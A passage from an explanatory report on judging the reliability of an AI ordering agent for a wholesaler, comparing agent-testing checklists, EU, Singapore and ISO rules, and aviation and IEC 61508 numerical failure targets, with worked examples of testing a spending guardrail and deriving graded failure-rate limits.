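A small firm may prefer something simpler. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, provide a checklist with three stages:

- Before deployment, record every step the agent takes, identify the likeliest failures, set acceptance criteria, test the full process in a copy of the live system, and plan for human review and reversing mistakes.
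- In early use, watch for unusual sequences of steps, collect reports from users and correct runs that go wrong.
- Later, turn lessons from past runs into reusable instructions and report how thoroughly the tests cover the agent's possible failures.

The checklist contains no numerical thresholds. Huo and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted standard for how much agent testing is enough, but they recommend judging the distribution of results instead of a single run. A firm could therefore use the average cost of the worst 5% of simulated months as one of its criteria.

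Two of Huo and colleagues' suggestions need care in purchasing. They recommend asking an agent to reflect on a failed task and try again, but if a supplier received the first order and only the confirmation failed, a retry would buy the goods twice. They also suggest turning lessons into new instructions, which changes the agent. They advise checking that it then does better on similar tasks, but the wholesaler should also check that it has not become worse at others.

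### Rules in Europe, Singapore and international standards

The EU AI Act reserves many of its strictest requirements for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and safety systems for utilities. Ordering stock is not on that list, so an agent that only buys food would normally be exempt from them. An agent that also screens job applicants, like the one that recruited baristas for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, could be subject to them. Hsu and colleagues point out that even for high-risk uses, the Act requires processes such as logging and human oversight, which do not measure how reliably a deployed agent works.

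Hsu and colleagues describe a model for controlling financial agents that the Monetary Authority of Singapore and its industry partners published in July 2026. Before an agent acts, software checks the agent's identity, its authority and the firm's risk limits, then records the decision. The model is for finance, but a wholesaler could check purchase orders in the same way. Singapore also published voluntary guidance on agents in January 2026 for organizations in general, which would apply to purchasing too.

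The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organizations in any industry manage AI. An accredited auditor could certify the wholesaler's management system, including its oversight of the ordering agent, but the certificate would not show how often the agent makes costly mistakes.

### Numerical targets in aviation and industrial safety

Other industries do set numerical limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, AC 25.1309, sets stricter limits for more severe failures. A system failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and about once in 100,000 hours for one that significantly reduces safety margins.

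IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for protective functions, such as a valve that closes when pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions used at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions used more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
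| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

For an ordering agent, the closest equivalent to the valve is a guardrail. Suppose the wholesaler's agent attempts a ruinous order about once a year, and the guardrail misses one such order in 1,000. A ruinous order would get through about once in 1,000 years. The wholesaler could test the guardrail in an afternoon by sending it 3,000 varied ruinous orders. If it blocked them all, the wholesaler could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 orders like those. Reaching the same confidence in the combined failure rate by testing the agent and guardrail together in live use would take about 3,000 years without a failure. The calculation assumes that the guardrail does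 not fail for the same reason as the agent, for example because both use a price list with the wrong unit.

Directly showing that a model fails no more than once per billion hours would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or more than 340,000 years for a single system, so these standards do not imply that anyone can measure a failure rate that low. Aviation engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of independent parts. If two such parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

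That calculation does not work for two agents that run the same model, because they may make the same mistake. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliability of separate agents without evidence that they fail independently. Aviation authorities and IEC 61508 rely mainly on strict development and testing methods to control software faults, and use failure probabilities chiefly for hardware. Requiring proof that a language model has a very low failure rate would therefore go beyond what they usually require for conventional software.

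There is still a good case for numerical targets, because a buyer can put them in a contract and a supplier cannot easily reinterpret them after a failure. Limits graded by severity would also stop firms from treating a $50 mistake and a $2 million one as equal.

However, a single limit for every firm makes less sense for financial losses than for deaths. An aircraft crash is unacceptable for any airline, but a $50,000 loss might close a small shop and barely affect a supermarket chain. A strict limit could also encourage firms to define failures narrowly or leave difficult cases out of the operational envelope. The market-access rule avoids some of these problems by requiring stockbrokers to set limits on orders instead of meeting a maximum failure rate.

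A firm could set its own graded targets. In the earlier example, the wholesaler's agent saves $20 on each order. Suppose the wholesaler is willing to give up an average of $2 of that saving to each class of failure:

maximum failure rate = $2 ÷ cost of one failure

| Cost of one failure | Maximum rate | Clean orders needed to show it | Time at 50 orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 250 | 750 | 15 days |
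| $50,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 | 4 years |
| $2 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 164 years |

The wholesaler could check the first target on its own. To check the second, it would need records from other firms that use the same agent under similar conditions. It could not realistically verify the third from its own orders, so it would do better to limit how much the agent can spend and test how reliably that limit works.
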